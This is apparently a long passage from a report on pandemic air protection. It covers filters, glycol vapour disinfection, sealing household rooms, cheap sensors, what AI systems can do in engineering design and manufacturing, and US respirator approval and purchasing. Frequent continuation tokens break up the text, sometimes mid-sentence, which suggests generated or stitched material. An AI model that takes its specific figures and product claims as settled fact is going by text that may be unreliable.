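Removing particles doesn't guarantee fewer infections. Lerner and colleagues cite research suggesting that portable cleaners may not stop an infection spreading at all in places like kindergartens, where children are in constant close contact. They also describe a tuberculosis outbreak at a university, where raising ventilation to 14 or 15 air changes an hour was associated with 97% fewer infections among close contacts. The university used fresh air rather than filters, and other precautions may have contributed, since outbreaks usually prompt them. But cleaner air should help most when people sit apart, as students do in a lecture room.

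Filters alone give far too little protection against a very contagious disease. In another measles simulation, a school had HEPA filters in its ducts, much more ventilation and large portable cleaners. Its unvaccinated pupils still faced 30 times the risk of vaccinated pupils in an ordinary school. RAND's target of 2.5 eACH is enough only if people also wear good respirators.

### Triethylene glycol vapour

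Triethylene glycol is a liquid that gas companies use to dry natural gas and theatres use to make fog. Its vapour is invisible at low concentrations. *Glycol vapor pathogen disinfection* (Siddiqui and Pannu, 2026) explains how the vapour probably disinfects air. It condenses on or dissolves into the tiny droplets that carry microbes until they contain a lot of glycol. The glycol draws water away from the microbes and makes their membranes leak. It may also make the proteins that a virus uses to enter cells change shape too early, so the virus can no longer infect them.

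*Inactivation of airborne pathogen surrogates by triethylene glycol* (Desai, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest recent tests. The researchers released nine harmless stand-ins for dangerous microbes into a chamber with 0.7 to 2 milligrams of glycol per cubic metre. After 10 minutes, 98% of each of the two viruses and 58 to 95% of the various bacteria were inactive. By 35 minutes, at least 99% of every microbe was inactive except the mould spores, which took 50 minutes to reach about 95% even with nearly three times as much glycol. For the microbes that were inactivated faster, the researchers calculate that the effect was equivalent to 12 to 18 air changes an hour.

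Some of the team work for the product's maker. The team tested all but one of the microbes only once and left out the proteins in saliva and mucus, which might shield a real pathogen. Other researchers measured 9 to 17 equivalent air changes per hour (eACH) against one of the same viruses in ventilated rooms.

How well the vapour works also depends on the room. Siddiqui and Pannu report that it worked best at about 55% humidity, and less well with more ventilation or better filters. So its effect doesn't simply add to that of a box fan running in the same room.

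Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that glycol can cut airborne pathogens 10,000-fold in still air, but only about thirtyfold once air moves in and out. Even a thirtyfold cut requires a fairly closed room. If glycol provides 12 to 18 equivalent air changes per hour (eACH), it would cut pathogens 13- to 19-fold in a room ventilated at one air change an hour, and 25- to 37-fold at half an air change an hour.

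The evidence on whether glycol vapour prevents infections is old and mixed. Over three winters from 1941 to 1944, wards with the vapour in a children's hospital had 96% fewer colds than wards without it. Lerner and colleagues note that other trials from that period, in hospitals and barracks, gave less clear results. Interest faded partly because the equipment of the time couldn't keep the vapour's concentration steady, a problem that makers of fog machines have since largely solved.

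### Is it safe to breathe for months?

Monkeys and rats that lived for 12 to 18 months in air saturated with triethylene glycol showed no harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency tested one product and let six states use it indoors under emergency exemptions. The usual workplace limit is 10 milligrams per cubic metre, well above the levels in the tests.

Siddiqui and Pannu describe studies in which theatre workers exposed to glycol fog, at an average of 0.49 milligrams per cubic metre, had irritated noses and throats. Those who worked closest to the machines had poorer lung function, and those with more exposure over two years reported more wheezing. Siddiqui and Pannu expect disinfection to use much less glycol than theatres do. The chamber tests did use much less than the dense fog beside a machine, which can reach tens of milligrams per cubic metre, but their 0.7 to 2 milligrams was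 above the theatre workers' average. Theatrical fog contains other glycols and comes from a hot element, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, these findings are a good reason to study continuous exposure, especially in people with asthma, before anyone recommends the vapour for schools.

BlueDot's *Systematically de-risk glycol vapors for blocking indoor airborne transmission* estimates that a focused team could settle the main questions about glycol vapour's safety, effectiveness and deployment in 18 to 24 months, for a few million dollars. In a pandemic of a disease that killed most of the people it infected, many would accept a sore throat from the vapour rather than wait for the results.

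### Could US output cover all industrial floorspace?

Snyder-Beattie says the United States already makes enough of the chemical to treat practically all its industrial floorspace around the clock, and many homes too. US output is probably about 80,000 tonnes a year, and industrial buildings enclose about 3 billion cubic metres, so the claim holds if treating each cubic metre takes less than about 27 grams a year.

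To keep the concentration steady, a dispenser has to replace what the room loses:

yearly use per cubic metre = concentration × losses per hour × 8,760

At 1 milligram per cubic metre and 2 air changes an hour, that is about 18 grams, which supports the claim. The workplaces RAND classes as critical total 4.8 billion cubic metres and would need about 30,000 tonnes over 130 days, roughly everything the country makes in that time.

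But this assumes that glycol leaves a room only with the outgoing air. Lerner and colleagues put consumption at 1 millilitre per 1,000 cubic feet per hour, or about 350 grams per cubic metre per year. At that rate, US output would treat only about 8% of industrial space. Much of the glycol may end up on walls and furniture, or the dispensers may release more than they need to. Before any government relies on the claim, somebody should run dispensers in real factories and weigh the glycol they use, which could settle the question in a few weeks.

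The dispensers are another limit, since one for 600 square feet costs just under $300. Snyder-Beattie suggests using household humidifiers or even damp towels instead, but nobody would know the vapour concentration.

### Turning a bedroom into a clean room

If a pathogen persisted outdoors, people would need somewhere to take off their respirators to eat and sleep. Biosecurity funders want tested instructions by the end of 2027 that let an untrained household cut the particles in a room a thousandfold and keep them at that level for at least a week. Informal tests with little more than tape and towels have achieved about a thirtyfold reduction.

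The gap between the informal result and the goal may be smaller than it looks, because the result is for the particles that are hardest to filter, while the goal counts everything up to 10 micrometres. Most bacteria measure about a micrometre, and filters catch particles of that size more easily.

Sealing a room and running a cleaner inside it will not be enough, though. The earlier formula for a pathogen in outdoor air shows why. With a for outdoor air changes an hour, f for the eACH from cleaners inside, and p for the share of outdoor particles that gets past any filter on the incoming air, it becomes

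indoor level / outdoor level = a·p / (a + f)

If unfiltered air enters at half an air change an hour, a thousandfold reduction needs about 500 eACH, which would take 33 four-filter box fans in the 1,800-cubic-foot room. If a fan instead brings in 2 air changes an hour through a filter that catches 99% of particles, cleaners inside the room need to add only 18 eACH for the same reduction. The fan also raises the pressure in the room, which keeps unfiltered air from leaking in. But if 1% of the incoming air slips around the filter, the reduction halves.

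Laboratories use this arrangement to keep mice without immune systems alive, with little more than plastic sheeting, filters and careful habits. It is uncertain whether households could copy it. Snyder-Beattie estimates that 60% of US houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a HEPA filter, and suggests making the filter from the fibreglass in the walls. Lerner and colleagues write that most existing whole-building systems aren't strong enough for HEPA. Both could be right, since pressurising one bedroom takes far less air than heating a building, and a larger filter resists the flow less. Many homes outside the United States have no ducts. In *Sealing my House Against Pathogens*, chillphysicsenjoyer describes trying to pressurise a British flat with a duct fan, a HEPA filter and insulation foam.

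All of these rooms lose their protection in a power cut. It is also unclear whether a thousandfold reduction would be enough, because nobody knows how much of such a pathogen the air would hold. *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000* argues that designers therefore have to aim for very high protection. If one particle could cause an infection and people would accept a 1% risk, a thousandfold reduction would be enough only where an unprotected person would inhale no more than about ten infectious particles over the whole period. Supporters of the thousandfold target think outdoor levels would often be low, and mainly want to keep people alive for about a year while others develop something better.

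### Sensors that can see a thousandfold difference

A household needs a particle sensor to tell whether its seals work. Professional counters are too expensive for most homes, but a basic monitor costs about $70, and the sensor inside one costs about $21. A simple sensor that plugs into a phone might cost less than $15 in bulk. The funders want a sensor that costs less than $1, or a tested plan for making sensors quickly in an emergency.

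Cheap sensors needn't be accurate for this, because only the ratio of outdoor to indoor readings matters. But they read from about 1 to 1,000 micrograms of particles per cubic metre, and outdoor air often contains only about 10. A room with a thousandth of that would be far below what they can detect.

Testers can get around this by filling the space outside the room with fine salt particles, to several hundred times the sensor's upper limit if necessary. They then use additional sensors in filtered boxes to link the high readings to the low ones. A laboratory could validate a design this way. Most families couldn't, but they could still use a $70 monitor to find a bad leak.

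### Where instructions could replace manufacturing

A page of instructions can largely replace a factory for making box-fan air cleaners. The parts are in shops and homes, the builder can see most mistakes, and even a badly built cleaner removes some particles. Setting up a clean room takes more guidance because every home differs. Snyder-Beattie imagines an AI assistant that looks at photographs of a home and tells its owner how to close the cracks and fit the filter.

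An AI assistant could also ask for sensor readings after each step and suggest where to look next. Without readings, it would have to guess, and some wrong guesses are dangerous. Restricting the air supply to a gas furnace can fill a house with carbon monoxide, and several people in a tightly sealed room need steady fresh air. The advice should therefore come from procedures that engineers have tested, and people should be able to download or print it before the network fails.

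AI could also help run the equipment. In *AeroSafe*, Tonmoy, Malladi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how long particles from a simulated cough would linger, and a robot used its predictions to move an air cleaner to the best spot. This cleared the air faster than leaving the cleaner in one place. Siddiqui and Pannu suggest using similar software to adjust glycol vapour as humidity and ventilation change, though nobody has tried it.

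Filter material, glycol and sensors still have to come from factories. To test how much more an AI assistant helps than a printed guide, researchers could give households the same box of parts, randomly assign each household the assistant or the guide, and measure the air in their bedrooms for a week.

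## What can AI systems do in engineering and manufacturing today?

AI systems can now draw many ordinary machine parts, set up routine simulations and do much of a factory's office work. They are less reliable with thin curved shapes and with parts that have to fit together, and a respirator has both. There is much less evidence on new materials and factory work, and hardly anyone seems to have used AI systems to design protective equipment. These systems are improving so fast that a result from 2025 is a poor guide to what they can do now.

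### Drawing a part that engineers can change

Engineers draw parts in computer-aided design (CAD) software. A good CAD model records the steps that built the shape and the dimensions that control it. An engineer can then widen a facepiece by changing one number, and the filter mounts move with it.

*Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) tested 13 AI agents (AI models with software that lets them use tools) on 100 tasks in FreeCAD, a free design program. In 30 tasks the agents had to build a part from a written description, in 30 they had to build a part and then a modified version, and in 40 they had to rebuild a part from an engineering drawing. One part was a connector 157 millimetres long, with a fork at one end, a split ring at the other and 44 specified dimensions. A program compared each design with a reference shape and checked its dimensions.

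The best agent in September 2026 used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and averaged 61%. It averaged 85% on the drawings, which implies about 45% on the written tasks, perhaps because a drawing leaves less to interpret. The scores measure how closely each part matched the reference, so an average of 61% doesn't mean that 61 of the 100 parts were usable.

Full marks wouldn't show that a facepiece seals. A model gets full credit for volume if it is within 0.1% of the reference. Suppose a facepiece contains 80 grams of silicone, and a groove 1 millimetre wide, half a millimetre deep and 20 millimetres long runs across its sealing edge. The groove removes only about 0.014% of the silicone, so the model still gets full credit for volume, but unfiltered air can get in through the groove. The other checks might detect the groove, but none of them measures leakage. Chen and colleagues warn that their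 checks don't certify that a part is ready for manufacture.

In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at one AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using cases from engineering practice. In the table, a "valid" CAD model is one whose surfaces enclose a proper solid without cutting through each other.

| Task | Result | Similar job for a respirator |
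|---|---|---|
| Design an object from a written description | 12 of 12 met the listed requirements, and 11 were valid | First version of a filter housing |
| Rebuild parts from drawings | All parts were valid in 6 of 8 cases | Copying an existing product |
| Make several parts that fit together | 1 of 3 sets could be assembled | Filter that locks onto a facepiece |
| Rebuild a shape from pictures | 6 of 6 were valid, but with errors in local details | Copying a curved facepiece |
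| Turn a fixed shape into an editable model | 4 of 11 were valid and passed all ten test changes | Making small and large sizes |

The perfect score in the first row overstates the quality of the designs. Some had gaps or lacked mechanical connections, but the list of requirements didn't cover these flaws. A customer asking for a respirator may likewise forget to specify that the valve must stay attached when someone pulls the strap.

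The model did worst on smooth, thin-walled shapes. When it rebuilt a curved control arm, it replaced the smooth sides with flat segments and small steps. This might do no harm on a bracket, but a respirator with a stepped sealing edge would press unevenly on the skin and leak.

Changing a dimension also caused errors in some models. In one case, making a housing deeper filled in its holes. Only six of the 11 editable models were valid enough for Zou and colleagues to test this way. They tried ten changes on each, and 52 of the 60 worked. All eight failures came from two models, which failed 40% of the time, so an engineer could try a few changes on each model and discard the models that fail.

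Some tasks took GPT-6 Astra more than three hours. Zou and colleagues consider this a serious drawback for designers who want quick feedback, but the delay hardly matters for a facepiece whose mould takes five weeks to build. A bigger problem is that extra time didn't reliably improve the part, because the model sometimes introduced new errors while correcting old ones.

Other models have similar weaknesses. *BenchCAD* (2026) tested more than ten models earlier in the year and found that they often recognised the type of part but missed small engineering details or failed to make a local change correctly.

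### Simulations that finish and simulations that are right

A program simulates how a part bends by dividing it into thousands of small pieces and calculating the forces between them. It simulates air flow similarly, by dividing the air into small cells. Setting up either simulation takes skill, but AI agents now do it fairly well in routine cases.

In *PDE-Agents* (2026), a team of AI agents completed 85.4% of its simulations at the first attempt and 97.8% after correcting its own errors. But people had already written and checked the program that did the calculations, so the agents only had to choose its settings. Success rates are lower when agents have to write the whole simulation. *PDE-Agents* cites about 60% at the first attempt for an older system based on GPT-4, and 71.8% for the best model in a wider test of 39 problems.

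For air flow, it also cites OpenFOAMGPT 2.0, a system that succeeded in every one of more than 450 simulations, but success in such tests often means only that the program ran to the end. *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder benchmark that separately scores whether a simulation finishes, whether its numbers are sound and whether it meets the engineering target. The paper found that simulations that finished often failed one of the other two checks.

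*A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) found that coding agents could simulate two-dimensional fluid flow around a single obstacle, but had more trouble with mistakes that produce no error message, such as failing to represent an obstacle properly in the grid of cells.

A mask simulation would be prone to the same mistake. If a gap beside the nose is 0.2 millimetres wide and the grid cells around it are 1 millimetre wide, the grid may leave out the gap. The simulation would finish normally and predict a perfect seal. These agents are safer to use on air cleaners, because the important openings are centimetres wide and an engineer can check the predicted flow with a meter in a few minutes.

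In shape optimisation, a program changes a dimension in a CAD model, simulates the result, keeps the change if it helps and repeats this hundreds of times. This works only if the model rebuilds without errors after each change and the simulation accurately predicts the properties that matter. If a respirator simulation misses narrow leaks, the optimiser may even select shapes that have them, because a thinner or stiffer edge could improve comfort or lower cost without reducing the simulated protection.

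### New materials and light sources

A better filter fibre, a cheaper rubber or an efficient far-UVC chip would be more valuable than a slightly better facepiece shape. AI systems can suggest candidate materials quickly, but somebody then has to make and measure each one. There doesn't appear to be a well-documented case of an AI system finding a filter fibre, facepiece rubber or far-UVC emitter that has reached a product. In 2024, far-UVC researchers proposed a computer search for new light-emitting crystals, which would be a natural place to start.

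Good predictions from a chemical formula may not be enough for filter material. A model given only the formula of polypropylene would miss how the plastic crystallises, which largely determines whether the fabric holds its charge. The model would also need data on temperatures, air speeds and cooling from real production lines, and the companies that own those lines have little reason to publish that data.

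Electronics may be easier. On its product page for Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026, Anthropic says the model can design hardware components and "engineer fully functional electronic devices". If so, it might help improve the power supply in a krypton chloride lamp. But this is a company's description of its own product, and a working circuit would still have to be developed into one that can run for 10,000 hours on a ceiling.

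### From a drawing to a production line

Moulded plastic parts usually need a slight taper, called draft, so that they come out of the mould without sticking. Zou and colleagues found that in some complex cases, GPT-6 Astra approximated tapered and hollowed-out shapes with plain blocks and cuts. Unlike a soft silicone facepiece, a rigid filter housing can't stretch as a worker removes it from the mould. A mould designer would have to correct these designs before anyone cut the steel mould.

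The machine tools that cut the mould need instructions. The programmer first has to identify every hole, slot and pocket, because each may need a different cutter. GPT-6 Astra did this correctly for three of six 3D models. In two others it found all the features but also listed some surfaces that needed no separate machining. In the last it counted two holes as one and mistook the outside of a cylinder for a hole. It took an average of 85 minutes on each complex model.

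An extra item on the list takes a human checker a few minutes, but a cut in the wrong place can ruin a block of steel and days of work. For now, it makes sense for the AI system to prepare the list and an experienced toolmaker to approve it.

None of these tests covers process control, which means adjusting a press or a melt-blown line while it runs. The closest result is probably from *PDE-Agents*, since choosing settings for a trusted program resembles choosing settings for a machine. But repeated failures in a simulation waste very little, while a badly adjusted line can produce a large amount of useless fabric.

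AI systems do better at the paperwork. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote that follows WHO standards. By February 2026, experts judged the best system's work to be at least as good as a professional's in 74% of tasks.

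An AI system could therefore probably find and compare suppliers of elastic, draft the orders and write the training manual. But GDPval tasks provide the information a worker needs or let them find it online. Buyers in 2020 needed to know which sellers were honest and had goods to ship, and they often couldn't find that out from a website.

### Robots, mostly in simulation

Anthropic also tested its models on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics benchmark that uses simulated robots. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 39.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. The improvement between Fable versions is large, but respirator valve flaps and elastic straps bend and stick to things, which makes them harder to simulate and handle than rigid blocks.

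Factories also need much higher success rates than these. Suppose a robot performs ten steps to assemble an elastomeric respirator and gets each one right 99% of the time. The share of good respirators is then

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

Making 40 million respirators in 90 days means making 444,000 a day, and that failure rate would leave more than 42,000 of them faulty every day. To cut the faulty share to about 1%, each step would have to succeed 99.9% of the time, or a machine would have to catch the failures.

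Ordinary automation, such as the machines that assemble N95s, reaches such rates without AI by repeating one task in exactly the same way. A robot that can learn new tasks would be most useful for work that has no specialized machine yet, such as threading straps during the first weeks of production. Laboratory tasks such as loading filter samples into a tester are easier for robots because the work is repetitive, the samples are flat, and dropping one does little harm.

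### AI on protective equipment so far

The clearest example of AI applied to this equipment is AeroSafe, the robot that moves an air cleaner to the best spot in a room. It makes better use of an existing air cleaner but doesn't help design or produce one.

Researchers have long used conventional mathematics to study masks. *Mathematical Modelling of Face Coverings for Virus Protection* (2025) discusses a Virustatic neck gaiter made of stretchy, breathable fabric that reduces leaks around the edge. The analysis separates the share of exhaled air that escapes around the fabric from the share of particles that the covering catches. An AI agent could run such models for thousands of designs. But the share of air that escapes depends on the wearer's face, so each worker still needs a fit test.

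Companies make broader claims. Anthropic recommends Claude Fable 5.2 for designing objects "for the real world", but the model's product page doesn't mention respirators, air cleaners or ultraviolet lamps. Nobody appears to have published evidence of an AI-designed respirator passing fit tests on a reasonable number of people.

This may reflect a lack of interest more than a lack of ability. GPT-6 Astra can already design a plausible filter housing in an hour or two, and a workshop could print it the same day. Few companies sell reusable respirators, and those that do already have designs that work.

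### What the Remote Labor Index does and doesn't measure

People often cite *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) as evidence of how much paid work AI can do. It gave AI agents the clients' instructions and files from 240 finished projects, bought mostly from freelancers. The work had taken the freelancers 29 hours on average. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's result as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

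Scores have risen quickly since then. The best score was about 4% in February 2026. Later that year, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and in November Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Some of the rise comes from more generous conditions. Agents in the first tests typically had an hour and spent an average of $2.34 per project, while Fable 5 had up to 24 hours and a budget of $150. But Brand and Burnham note that Claude Opus 4.5 already had much more time and better software than those first agents and still scored only about 4%, so better models probably explain most of the later increase.

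The index contains little that resembles making a respirator. According to Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index*, 3D modelling makes up 12% of the projects, architecture 7% and product design 6%. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that need physical labour, and the final set has no projects from the freelance site's categories for mechanical engineering, electronics or contract manufacturing. In one project, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model and five short animations of a set of earbuds. These were for marketing, and a factory couldn't have used them to make the earbuds.

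If 3D modelling and product design together make up 18% of the index, an agent could score 41.3% overall whether it passed all of those projects or none of them.

In one task, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone. The Center for AI Safety judged Fable 5's 3D model much better than those of earlier systems, but the prongs that hold the stone looked crude, and a client wouldn't have accepted it. The evaluators inspected the ring on a screen, so they didn't test whether it would hold the stone.

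Brand and Burnham expect that even AI systems with very high scores on such benchmarks would change jobs more than replace them, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time assigning them and checking the results. For respirators, checking the results costs more than doing the tasks.

### Why a proof is easier to check than a mask

AI has advanced fastest in software and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. A programmer can write tests that run in seconds, and a proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof. This helps twice. During training, developers can reward a model for millions of answers that pass. Later, the model can make many attempts and keep one that works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

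1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A system that is right 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one right answer in 100 independent attempts. Without a reliable way to tell which attempts are right, the answer it chooses will still be right only 5% of the time.

An unreliable checker isn't much better than none. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it so that its scores matched human judgements of older models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%, so at most about a third of the projects the judge accepted were good. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the model and inspect it carefully to notice this.

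A mask designer who trusts pictures or a weak simulation will be fooled in the same way. The only convincing check is to make the mask and put it on people. A workshop with twenty 3D-printed moulds and silicone that sets in about four hours could try dozens of shapes a week. A steel production mould takes about five weeks, so a team has time for only two in 90 days. The AI system therefore has to experiment with silicone prototypes, and the steel mould has to be nearly right the first time.

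Fit tests need many people but can be done quickly. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of wearers will fail, a team needs about 300 people to be tested with no failures, because if 1% of wearers failed, the chance of all 300 passing would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). At ten minutes per person, that is 50 hours of testing, which ten testers could finish in a day. They would need volunteers with a wide range of faces, and a manufacturer could recruit them while it waits for the prototypes.

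Ageing is harder to speed up. Engineers often estimate shelf life by storing samples in a warm oven, using the rule of thumb that chemical ageing doubles in speed with every 10°C rise in temperature. At 30°C above normal storage temperature, samples age eight times as fast, so proving a shelf life of ten years takes 15 months. Raising the temperature further can cause damage that would never happen in a warehouse. An AI system could help choose which rubbers to test, but it couldn't make them age faster. In an emergency, a buyer could settle for proof that the mask lasts a year, which would take six to seven weeks.

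## Who approves the equipment, and who buys it?

US employers whose workers need respirators must choose models that NIOSH has approved, and approval recently took 65 days on average. A far-UVC lamp for an office needs hardly any approval. A lack of buyers limits both products more than regulation does. Advocates have proposed several remedies, but the government has adopted few of them. Most of the new biodefence money announced in 2026 is for detection, data and medicine.

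### Getting a respirator approved

Suppose a small company has designed an elastomeric half mask for people who work in power stations. It must first test the mask, then apply to NIOSH with data showing that it meets federal requirements, which cover how many particles get through the filters, how hard it is to breathe and whether the valves leak. If the company has never held an approval, NIOSH also inspects its factory. NIOSH then runs its own tests and, if the mask passes, issues a certificate. Afterwards, NIOSH audits the factory and tests masks from shops.

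NIOSH charges low fees to certify respirators. Its *Respirator Certification Fees and STPs Overview* lists $200 for the application, $2,500 for a first visit to a US factory and $100 for the certificate. Each test costs extra. A filter test on a powered respirator, for example, costs $150, according to FindLaw. A company with one factory and one approved model then pays $3,881 a year, plus the cost of audits.

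Approval time matters more. The average application took 100 days in 2024 and 65 days between mid-May 2025 and January 2026, according to NIOSH's *eNews* (2026). In RAND's outbreak scenario, half of all critical workers have caught the disease by day 79. A company that applied on the first day and waited 65 days for approval would have two weeks left before that point to make and deliver its masks.

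Companies that already make an approved model can avoid much of this delay. If they open another plant, NIOSH may only need to review the paperwork, for $400. In a pandemic, an approved model from a new plant would probably reach workers sooner than a better mask that an AI system had just designed. But NIOSH approves the facepiece and filters as one product, so a manufacturer that switches to a different filter fabric during a shortage may need approval for the change.

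The 65-day average also comes from a calm period. According to the trade magazine ISHN, NIOSH's respirator laboratory made 1,776 approval decisions from 2021 through 2023, or about 1.6 a day. If applications arrived at three times that rate and NIOSH kept deciding at the same pace, the backlog would grow by 3.2 a day. After 60 days, a new applicant would have about 190 extra applications ahead of it, which would add four months to its wait. NIOSH could shorten the wait for important products by reviewing them first. It already puts shops' own-brand versions of existing respirators last, because they don't add to supply.

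In 2024, NIOSH warned manufacturers of temporary delays to applications that required tests on people. It had issued emergency approvals during COVID-19 but revoked them in 2023.

### The 2025 layoffs

The approval system depends on one NIOSH laboratory, which nearly closed in 2025. That April, the Trump administration laid off more than 90% of NIOSH's staff of over 1,300, according to the National Association of Manufacturers. The laboratory's workforce fell from 120 to 70, TribLive reported. Further layoff notices stopped its work partway through around 100 applications, according to CBS News.

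The government soon brought back 328 NIOSH employees, according to ASSP, a society of safety professionals. In January 2026 the government withdrew the layoff notices, which allowed most of the staff to return (about 873 positions, according to UCSF). It is unclear how many of these people work on respirators.

Approvals have resumed, but at a slower pace. NIOSH granted 528 in 2025, according to Textile World's *AMMA Welcomes NIOSH Turnaround as Joint Win for Trump Administration* (2026), and 142 in the first half of 2026, according to NIOSH (2026). Of the 142, 87 were for breathing apparatus with its own air supply, like the kind firefighters use. Only 43 were for the group that includes N95s and elastomerics with particle filters, and 11 were for powered respirators. The slowdown may be because companies applied less often. In *NIOSH Staffing Cuts Reversed*, the trade association ISEA calls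 the outlook for the restored staffing positive but not guaranteed.

### Extra rules for hospitals

A second regulator, FDA, oversees respirators for medical use because it treats them as medical devices. Surgical N95s need extra tests for flammability, fluid resistance and harm to the body, according to Nelson Labs' *NIOSH N95 Mask Tests*. Colleen Miller of NIOSH told a National Academies workshop that these requirements add nothing to respiratory protection. Even so, hospital staff insisted on surgical N95s during the pandemic when they could have used industrial ones.

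In 2024, Walker and colleagues reported that hospitals could use new models of reusable (elastomeric) respirator only under an emergency use authorisation, although a few older models had been in hospitals for decades. FDA can issue such an authorisation for a product that may be effective when there is no adequate approved alternative. The authorisation is temporary, so hospitals have little reason to adopt a new model for everyday work. Walker and colleagues want FDA to approve existing elastomeric models permanently and to share a single application with NIOSH.

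These rules affect only a minority of the workers who would need respirators. In ALLFED's low estimate, 3.3 million of the 14 million critical workers are in health care.

### Fit-testing 16 million people

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces US workplace safety rules, which require employers to arrange a medical evaluation, training and a fit test before workers use tight-fitting respirators on the job. Employers must repeat the fit test every year and whenever a worker switches models. If each test takes 15 minutes, testing the 16 million critical workers in RAND's estimate would take 4 million hours, or a 40-hour week for 100,000 testers.

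OSHA can relax these rules in an emergency. In March 2020 it told inspectors not to penalise health care employers for missing annual fit tests if they had made a good-faith effort to comply, but workers still needed an initial fit test. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wants OSHA to say in advance which rules it would relax, so that employers know what they can do with stored respirators. It would be better to relax the medical evaluation than the initial fit test, because a badly fitting mask can lose most of its protection.

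In 2025 OSHA proposed dropping the medical evaluation for disposable respirators and loose-fitting powered ones, but not for elastomeric ones. That August it gave the public another 60 days to comment, according to PRIA's *OSHA Delays Respirator Health Check Rule Feedback* (2025).

### Selling a far-UVC lamp

A company can sell far-UVC lamps for offices or schools without federal approval. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classes a germicidal lamp as a "pesticide device", so the company has to register its factory, print the factory's number on the label and report its output every year. It can't make false claims, but it doesn't have to send EPA evidence that the lamp works.

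FDA also regulates products that emit radiation, and manufacturers must report defects and accidental exposures. But it has no performance standard for 222-nanometre lamps, and OSHA has no ultraviolet limit of its own, so installers rely on the voluntary exposure limits. Building inspectors often want a safety mark from a private testing laboratory as well.

If the company markets the lamp for a medical purpose, such as killing bacteria in the air of hospital wards, the lamp becomes a medical device. FDA then has to clear it, usually by comparing it with a similar device already on sale. The fee is about $25,000, or less for a small company. FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time it waits for the applicant to answer questions. In March 2020 it said it would let companies sell many germicidal lamps and air purifiers without this clearance during the pandemic. That policy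 ended in 2023.

Lamps are lightly regulated, so they are easy to start selling, but buyers have trouble telling good ones from bad. Anne Miller of Project N95 told the National Academies workshop that NIOSH's standards helped greatly in the pandemic because buyers could trust the product and later batches of it. A similar certification mark for lamps could cover light output, ozone and harmful longer wavelengths. In 2023 ASHRAE, the society that writes US ventilation standards, published a standard on infectious aerosols that includes tests for air cleaners. It is voluntary unless a local building code adopts it.

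### How Europe does it

In the European Union, a manufacturer can choose among many authorised testing bodies, so layoffs at one wouldn't stop approvals everywhere. The testing body examines a sample of the respirator, then regularly checks either the finished products or the factory's quality system. The European standards for half masks and disposable respirators include leakage tests on ten people. In the United States, Colleen Miller still hoped in 2023 that NIOSH's regulations would add a fit requirement.

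On 13 March 2020 the European Commission advised national authorities to allow safe equipment onto the market before its assessment was complete. It also said that governments could buy equipment for health workers that lacked the usual CE safety mark. Having many testing bodies makes fraud harder to spot, and in 2020 some sellers used certificates from organisations that had no authority to issue them.

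### Why so few people buy in advance

An employer who buys respirators receives only a small part of the benefit. FAS estimates that an infected employee can cost an employer $340 a day, so preventing a ten-day absence saves $3,400. If the disease kills 1% of the people it infects and we value a life at $10 million, preventing the infection is worth $100,000 to the worker, about 30 times as much as to the employer. It also protects everyone that worker would have infected.

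FAS puts the cost of reusable respirators at about $3 per critical employee per year, and the chance of a future pandemic at 4 to 11% or more over 20 years. The lower figure is about 0.2% a year. If a respirator has a 50% chance of preventing one ten-day absence in a pandemic, the employer's expected saving is

0.002 × 0.5 × $3,400 = $3.40 a year

This is only 40 cents more than the respirator costs, and a few minutes of a manager's time would use that up. The expected benefit to the worker is about $100 a year. Some employers may also expect the government to provide respirators in an emergency.

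Hospitals have another reason not to buy elastomeric respirators. Many buy through purchasing groups that look for the lowest price, and an elastomeric costs more at first, even if it saves money later. Walker and colleagues report that a hospital may face penalties or higher prices if it buys outside its group.

Manufacturers have even less reason to prepare. If a spare production line costs K a year to maintain, and the chance of a pandemic is p a year, the line pays for itself only if the profit from it in a pandemic is at least

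K / p

A 50% chance of another pandemic as bad as COVID-19 over 25 years is about 2.7% a year, so the profit would have to be 37 times the yearly cost. At 0.2% a year, it would have to be 500 times the yearly cost. Governments are unlikely to tolerate such profits during an emergency. Foreign competition can also remove them, as US manufacturers found after the FDA authorised imported respirators in April 2020.

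### Ways to create demand

Walker and colleagues propose a first federal purchase of 200,000 reusable respirators, which would cost about $10 million. That would cover many frontline hospital workers but only about 1% of the 16 million workers RAND counts as critical. RAND recommends stockpiling enough for the whole vital workforce. The purchase would help manufacturers mainly if the government committed to further orders. Companies need to know how many facepieces and filters to make, in which sizes and to which standards, before they invest in machines.

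The same proposal suggests a way to start production early without a large financial risk. CDC would decide in advance which warning signs should trigger higher output. If the alarm turned out to be false, the stockpile would buy the surplus and order less the next year, so the government would mostly just be buying some respirators early.

There is no clear sign that the government has made the first purchase, though it seldom discloses what the stockpile holds. Participants in the 2024 meeting complained that people had been discussing the need for reusable respirators for more than two decades.

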